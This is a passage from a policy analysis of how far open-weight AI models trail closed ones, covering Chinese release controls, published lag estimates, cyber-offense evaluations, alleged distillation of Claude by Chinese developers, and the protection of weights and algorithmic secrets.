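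Chinese scholars have proposed ways to decide which open releases to limit. Chen Bing of Nankai University would require only registration for basic open technology, impose security reviews and export controls on frontier technology, and generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. Huang Li would bar the release of models that could help make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The ban on models that can find flaws would cover almost any strong coding model.

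In October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open models.

Beijing still mostly allows open releases. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights soon afterwards. Beijing also has reasons to keep allowing releases.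 Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China offset its shortage of computing power, because developers abroad improve the models and Chinese chip makers can tune their hardware to them.

Binding limits would therefore need the agreement of at least the United States and China. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on tests for biological weapons risks out of self-interest. MacCarthy would make access to the American market conditional on passing the same tests, to give China a reason to join. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. An agreement not to publish certain models would be easier to monitor than most arms agreements because a release, unlike training, which a state can do in secret, has to be public to have any effect.

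A developer could still cheat by letting its weights leak and blaming a thief, and a real thief could do the same damage without the developer's help. If Alibaba kept a model closed because it was dangerous and an employee posted the file online, keeping it closed would only have delayed its release. A company that stops publishing its best models therefore has to guard them.

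## How far open models trail closed ones

The sooner an open model matches a closed one, the less a thief gains by stealing the closed one. Estimates of how far open models lag, published since October 2025, range from about two months to ten. They differ mostly because researchers test different skills and count the months differently. In nearly all the estimates, the count starts when the closed model goes on sale, though its developer may already have been using it for months.

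### Counting the months

To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released at the beginning of September 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

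By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Some researchers report the lag on the day of an open release, while others average it across all days in a period, which gives a higher figure. If a company released an open model every two months, and each was two months behind on its release day, the lag would grow from two months to four before each new release and average three.

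The measured gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, when it was only 52 days behind. Counting to the release of the weights makes sense for judging what criminals can download, but judging what Moonshot could already do requires counting to the earlier date, or to the day the company finished the model.

All these lags are for gaps that open models have already closed. A developer deciding how well to guard a new model wants to know when an open one will match it, but so far only a minimum lag is known. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 368 on the same index. In early December no open model had reached that score, so the lag at that level was known only to be longer than three weeks.

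### Months behind and points behind

Researchers also report the score gap, which is how many points the best open model is behind the best closed one on a given day. The two measures are loosely connected:

score gap ≈ lag × points that closed models gain per month.

Open models can catch up with each closed model sooner and still fall further behind the best one. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and open models trail by six months, so the score gap is six points. If closed models then speed up to three points a month while the lag shrinks to four months, the gap doubles to 12 points.

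Over short periods the lag and the score gap move differently because models come out one at a time. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The score gap stays the same for weeks and then jumps when a closed developer releases a better model. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's capability index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead of K2.6, so the score gap had grown by 1.7 points and the lag by three days.

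K3.1 Pro also lost ground after its release. When it went on sale in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Part of the change may come from the index itself, since Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions. But closed models did improve sharply in that time. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That eight-point gain equals the average gap between open and closed models earlier in the year.

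An open model can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag determines how long someone who stole a closed model's weights would have an advantage, and the score gap indicates how large that advantage would be.

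### The main estimates

Most estimates come from a few groups. Epoch AI has measured the lag on general ability twice, and Barry applied Epoch's approach to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI has tested only hacking, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests several fields. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) covers work that companies now give to AI agents, such as programming and online research.

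| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall and on hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
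| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 on agents' work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Epoch AI's first estimate of the lag is less precise than it looks, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag also varied a great deal over the period. Epoch AI estimates that it disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was statistically tied with the best closed model.

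The second estimate depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. To judge significance, it redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted it as having caught up. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months, which rose to six when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score.

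The generous rule also explains why Epoch's four-month lag seems too short for the average score gap it reports. That gap is eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A six-month lag fits better. A developer that wants to know when a thief's advantage is gone should prefer the stricter figure, because a model that wins one trial in 20 is probably still weaker.

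It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues think that open developers catch up with each new type of model in half the time they needed for the last. Open developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first good agents. This trend is based on three generations, and the six-month figure doesn't fit a halving very well. Epoch's average lag, however, rose slightly between its two estimates, and a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

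### One model, five lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026, shows how much depends on the test.

| Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
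| CAISI's five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers can see some tests in advance. The analysis of 17 benchmarks compared nine whose questions are public with eight whose questions are private. For each benchmark, it set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open model did. This gave about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

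Open models may trail closed ones by longer in real work than on public benchmarks. Open developers may have failed to remove published test questions from their training data, or they may have trained their models on tasks very similar to the tests. Closed developers can do this too, but they have less reason to chase scores because they have more customers, and so more evidence of how their models do in real work. Epoch finds that open models do worse on private tests, and gives training towards public benchmarks as a plausible reason. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

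But private benchmarks can exaggerate the lag. Their owners often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server makes a model look worse than it is. Some private questions have also reached closed developers, which would make closed models look better. All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning tests were private, so some of the difference between public and private results may come from the subject tested. The true lag in general ability is probably somewhere between the two results.

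Estimates of the lag can differ even for the same two models. Raschka counts DeepSeek's R1 as matching o1-preview on its release, 130 days after o1-preview came out. Cloutier and colleagues, whose tests included harder mathematics and science questions, think open models caught up with o1-preview only when an updated R1 came out the following May, which doubles the lag.

### Short tasks, long tasks and money

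The size of the gap depends on the length of the tasks as well as on secrecy. AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular hacking skill. Eighteen suit someone with technical training but little experience of security, and eight would usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

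AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan, and gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But a real attack is more like the network test than a single short task, so the seven-month gap is the more relevant figure for a developer worried that thieves would use its model to break into companies.

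Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, also did less well on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks and that it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones.

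Tests usually give every model the same number of tokens, which favours expensive models. In AISI's network test, a run that used all 100 million tokens allowed cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and against a real company each failure might alert the defenders. But for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, the gap between a cheap open model and an expensive closed one may be smaller than the lag measured in tests.

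Results also depend on how hard the testers try, because a model often does better after someone has adjusted its instructions and tools to suit it. AISI made no special effort to do this, and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly as a result. A state or a well-run gang with an open model and a few months would make the effort. AISI's tests also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models, open and closed, did better than they would against a well-protected company.

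### CAISI's eight months and its critics

CAISI's figure of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is twice the average lag that Epoch published in the same month. CAISI borrows a method from educational testing, called item response theory, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

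Under the formula, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

On this scale, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also ran the model on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. This largely answers the worry about badly configured servers.

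Its method has weaknesses. It gives the five fields equal weight, however many tests each contains, so a single reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, makes up a fifth of the result, as does a single hacking benchmark, while each of three mathematics contests makes up a fifteenth. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three contests and much worse on the reasoning and hacking tests. It trails Opus 4.6 by about five percentage points in a simple average over the nine benchmarks, and by almost eight in an average over the five fields.

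Outsiders cannot check some of the most important results. CAISI wrote one of the programming tests itself and has not published it. It also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. In an online discussion of the 17-benchmark analysis, people were reluctant to add CAISI's results because it had not run the models under the same conditions as other testers. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 79%, while the benchmark's own team gave it 85%. CAISI says it averages the scores differently. This hardly affects comparisons within CAISI's own table, but it makes CAISI's scores difficult to combine with those of other testers.

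The weighting is easier to defend than the secrecy. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both scored above 90% on the mathematics contests, so those tests can no longer separate them and it makes sense to rely on harder ones. Two months later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a better model from a different Chinese company, was about six months behind overall, which shortened the lag by two months.

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months at hacking, the same as AISI's estimate for short tasks. In its full report on the model, CAISI still judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, because those models had improved a great deal in the four months.

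### The test of Kimi K3

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when its weights were released, and a joint British and American test in July shows how wide such a gap can be. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

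If those rates are right, an attacker would need about 11 attempts with K3 to match the chance of success of one attempt with the best closed model. Ten runs are too few to make the rates reliable, but they show that K3 was well behind and could still do harm. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

The testers also gave K3 the 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine on which Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview. A model gets partial credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash, and K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never ran code of its own choosing, which is what an attacker needs to take over a machine. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The overall scores show open models improving, even though K3 still lacked the ability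 that matters most to a thief.

The result was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only a few of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on this one benchmark. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right comparison for theft because a thief could remove them too, but it overstates the advantage an ordinary paying customer gets from those models.

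In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model, GLM-5.3, could now build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than six months earlier, so open models had matched at least part of its jump in hacking ability about as quickly as they had matched earlier, smaller advances.

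### The time before release

Almost all these estimates compare models that the public can use, so they ignore the time between a closed model's completion and its release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch has the same problem, because it can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and leading developers don't always release their best models.

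To find out how long a developer has a capability before everyone can download it, the missing interval has to be added:

full lag = time from closed completion to closed release + time from closed release to open release.

The time between the end of training and public release is known for only a few models. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of that class. Anthropic's staff were certainly using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5 came out.

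Adding 105 days to K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days at release gives about five and a half months. Adding GPT-4's 218 days instead gives more than nine. With Epoch's average lag of four months, the totals are about seven and a half and eleven months. Each sum uses one model's delay to correct another model's lag, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how long it had Fable 5.1 before selling it. On these estimates, the full lag may be two or three times the published one in some cases.

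The usual delay before release may be shorter. Developers had special reasons to hold back GPT-4 and Mythos, and a minor update needs less testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the early period that Cloutier and colleagues studied. But frequent releases don't prove that each model comes out quickly, since a developer can have several waiting at once.

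Open developers also hold finished models for a while. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before uploading its weights, and must have had the model for some time before that. This delay should be subtracted when estimating how far Moonshot's engineers are behind Anthropic's, but not when estimating how soon a criminal can download an equal model, which is possible only once the weights are out.

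Better data would not be hard to collect. For each model, a developer could publish the dates when it finished training and began internal use, along with the model's scores on private tests at that time. Open developers would have to do the same. Companies might not want to reveal how strong an unreleased model is, but a government tester with early access could publish the lag in months without the scores. For now, a closed developer can work out the full lag behind its own models far better than outsiders can, so outsiders cannot check any claim it makes that its lead is too short to justify better security, or so long that it needs government help to protect it.

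## How capability escapes without stolen weights

Open models might stay only months behind closed ones even if nobody stole any weights. A competitor can train a model on a closed model's answers, hire the people who built the closed model, or work out the same methods independently. Some people conclude that guarding weights is pointless because the capability will spread anyway. That depends on how much capability each route provides, who can use it, and whether it works on a model the developer hasn't released.

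### How distillation works

Distillation requires access to a stronger model, called the teacher. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers who want its answers must use resellers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the resellers run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

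The developer sends the teacher many thousands of similar prompts about one skill, such as fixing bugs in large programs, and discards the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the good ones word by word. Training adjusts the student's weights until it tends to answer as the teacher would. The developer can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's work. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

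A student model learns more from another model's reasoning than from its answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small Llama model on school mathematics problems. The model solved 0.8% of them before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers, and 52–55% after training on reasoning from three commercial models. The 0.8% score is so low that the untrained model was probably failing to set out its answers properly, so the gain may exaggerate how much mathematics it learned. On a harder set, training on reasoning raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Closed developers often hide their models' full reasoning and show a summary, but student models also learned something from summaries in the same experiments.

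### What a student misses

A student model can learn only from the answers it receives. The original technical form of distillation also copies the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't reveal enough information to do this.

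The collected answers also exclude any that the teacher's safeguards block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters stop advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. This explanation is plausible, but K3 may also have done poorly because building an exploit takes many steps, and long tasks are hard to learn by imitation.

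*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains why a student model that has only copied good answers has difficulty with long tasks. Developers now train frontier models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success, so it learns to recover from its own errors. The student has had little of this practice, so small errors build up over a long task. Lambert says that developers therefore have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves, using answers their own model generates, and that Chinese companies are good at it.

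Small students also fall further short of the teacher model than large ones do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. A 32-billion-weight student distilled from it scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-weight student scored 28.9%.

Obscure knowledge seems to pass between developers even less readily. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares models' wrong answers to questions about rare facts. Two models built from the same weights usually gave the same wrong answer to 30–55% of the questions that both got wrong, while models from different companies almost never did. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was an exception, matching models from four other developers 36–50% of the time, probably because Baidu trained it on a mixture of their outputs. The test might help a developer recognise its own stolen weights, although a match would not be proof.

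### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise its queries, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. On 23 February Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. In June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

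Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from its own records. It says details attached to the requests led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are fairly specific, but Anthropic has not published the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

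The White House offered less evidence. On 22 July Kratsios, its science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication, and Alibaba had not immediately responded to the June accusation either.

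China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July. The spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, had done so when it used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, as Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts.

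More evidence against the Chinese companies has since appeared. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites an advisory in which the National Security Agency and other US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable 5. It also cites Anthropic's reports of a Moonshot campaign between May and July, and of a 17-day campaign by Z.ai (also called Zhipu) before it released GLM-5.3. In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) described more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents that show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. The ministry's blanket denial is hard to reconcile with these documents.

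The models' writing and tool use also suggest that Claude's outputs influenced the Kimi models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 guessed which developer's model had written each text. It identified most texts by Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 correctly but attributed nearly every K3 and GLM-5.3 text to Claude. An earlier comparison, *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), found that Kimi K2's tool use resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5's more than some Anthropic models' did. These similarities can't show how Moonshot got Claude's outputs or how much ability its models gained along with the style. Fable 5 went on sale only about five weeks before K3 and was offline for nearly three weeks that summer, so its answers could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

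### Ordinary technique or theft

The July letter Nvidia published defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. Its signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but want narrow legal and commercial remedies. Kratsios also called legitimate distillation vital. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the distinction could let the administration act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. The three positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since Amodei also objects to industrial-scale distillation and not to open weights as such.

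Training on another model's outputs works the same way whether or not that model's owner has agreed to it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing this, while many Chinese developers publish models that anyone may learn from. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia, points out that an American startup may not train on Claude's outputs but may lawfully train on those of a Chinese model that allegedly learned from Claude. Sequoia proposes that frontier developers sell training rights to vetted Western companies and exclude the most sensitive biological and hacking skills.

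### How much of the lag distillation explains

Amodei wrote in Anthropic's reply to the letter that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal or superior. The best quantitative estimate, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is roughly consistent with this. The paper's evidence weakly suggests that distillation lets a developer reach broad frontier capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.

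Chinese developers seem to have collected enough data for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. At Fable's July price of $50 per million output tokens, 100 billion would cost $5 million, far less than training a frontier model. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter.

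A rough calculation turns the saving into months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, while better methods make each unit of it go about three times as far. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 15 a year. If distillation saves a factor *k*, it is worth

12 × ln *k* / ln 15 months.

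A threefold saving is therefore equivalent to about five months and a fivefold saving to about seven. A Chinese company that trails by six months with distillation might trail by 11 to 13 months without it. This estimate is crude, because Epoch AI's factor is a weak guess and distillation doesn't replace the experiments that use most of developers' computing power. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same large model with and without the American models' outputs, which probably only the Chinese developers could do.

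Lambert is more sceptical. He doesn't consider distillation crucial to the later stages of Chinese companies' training, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as a time gap. Copying a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem.

He also disputes that a student model can never overtake its teacher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Amodei is probably right about distillation alone, since a student that learns only from a public model starts after that model's release. But a company that distils can use the computing power it saves for its own research, and might get ahead that way.

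### Secrets that people carry

Unlike distillation, the theft of algorithmic secrets (unpublished knowledge of how to train better models) can start before a model exists. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that these secrets needed strong protection years before weights did, because American labs were already working out the methods behind much more powerful future models. He thought keeping them secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power, and that failing to do so was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

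His figure rests on his estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of secret progress and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. If their methods are only six months ahead, the advantage is less than twofold. Open models' short lag suggests that the real advantage is closer to this smaller figure, although distillation and leaks may have hidden a larger lead in methods.

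Aschenbrenner described thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, almost no background checks, and researchers who talked at parties in San Francisco. He still thought companies could protect the secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could explain them to an outsider in an hour.

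Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less optimistic about containing such knowledge. They call it "algorithmic insights", which covers methods for the main training run, for improving a model afterwards, and for running it more efficiently. With help from 20 experts, they list 44 ways to steal these insights, six of which do not appear in RAND's work on weights. Those six include getting an employee to reveal information in conversation, looking over their shoulder, and learning from former staff.

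A company can keep weights on a few servers, but the insights used to build a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and many employees need them to do their jobs. Some are short enough to explain over the phone. The most valuable insights are not necessarily harder to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is a compact idea. Outsiders can infer some insights from how a model behaves, though a subtle training trick may not be detectable this way. The experts rated several kinds of attack, including the use of exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs.

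The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) aim to stop the same classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of key devices for intrusions |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices for AI research |
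| ISL4 | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | No remote work on insights, nobody with access to two top compartments, on-site living quarters |

The upper levels interfere with research more than the equivalent levels for weights do, because they restrict how people talk, travel and combine ideas. Most experts with an intelligence background thought physical measures such as shielded rooms were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

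A company also has to secure its weights to protect its insights, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Each level of insight security therefore builds on a suitable level of weight security, though the two levels needn't match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it expects thieves to target the weights.

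### Rediscovery

Competitors can sometimes reproduce an advance without taking anything. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less computing power. Knowing that something is possible can be a large part of the discovery, because a company will then fund attempts it would otherwise have thought too risky.

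Rediscovering a method still takes time, and even a company that understood it on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy what works elsewhere. American developers can also read Chinese papers and study open models, which reduces China's net gain from the exchange of ideas.

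A developer can slow competitors' rediscovery of a capability by hiding what its model can do. Anthropic gave up much of that advantage when it announced Mythos Preview, because every competitor then knew what kind of hacking a model could achieve. Anthropic could hardly have warned software companies without revealing this.

### What withholding a model changes

The routes differ in what they deliver and what the recipient still needs.

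| Route | What the recipient gets | What he still needs | Does it work on an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Servers to run it | Yes |
| Distillation | Some of its behaviour | A good base model and computing power for training | Not directly |
| Algorithmic secrets | Methods, also useful for later models | Chips, data, engineers and training time | Yes |
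| Rediscovery | The knowledge that something is possible | All of these and his own research | Only if he hears of the capability |

Outsiders cannot directly distill a model that only the developer's staff can query. Withholding a model from the public may not prevent distillation completely, because someone could misuse a partner's account, and a public model may have some of the same abilities. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was not selling to the public. Once a public version goes on sale, as Fable 5 did, outsiders can distill it on a larger scale.

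Invented figures can illustrate how this affects the value of security. Suppose better weight security cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, and better protection of people and code cuts the chance that the key methods leak from 50% to 20%. If the developer sells access to the model, a rival also has a 70% chance of distilling the capability. For simplicity, suppose the routes are independent and any one is enough for a rival to obtain the capability.

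| What the developer improves | Chance that a rival gets an unreleased model's capability early | Chance for a model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 94% |
| Weight security only | 60% | 88% |
| Protection of people and code only | 68% | 90% |
| Both | 36% | 81% |

Improving both weight security and the protection of people and code reduces a rival's chance of gaining the capability by 44 percentage points for the unreleased model, but by only 13 for the model on sale. The objection that guarding the weights is pointless therefore has some merit for the model on sale. Withholding a model makes both kinds of protection more valuable. Improving both also achieves more than the sum of their separate effects, because a rival who fails by one route is less likely to succeed by the other.

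The example treats a leaked method as equal to a stolen model, which overstates the method's short-run value to the thief. If an equally capable open model arrives at month 6, a rival who steals the weights at month 1 has a five-month lead over the open release. If the rival instead gets the method at month 1 and needs three months to train a model with it, the lead is only two months. But the method could also improve every model the rival trains afterwards. A developer worried about a well-equipped state should therefore spend more on securing its people and code than the example suggests, particularly if its gains come from human research, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview.

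Stolen weights are more useful to criminals than leaked training methods or distillation. A gang with a dozen servers could only sell a training method, and it probably couldn't distil a frontier model well. It could run stolen weights if it rented enough servers. Leaks through staff are therefore a poor reason to relax protection of the weights against criminals.

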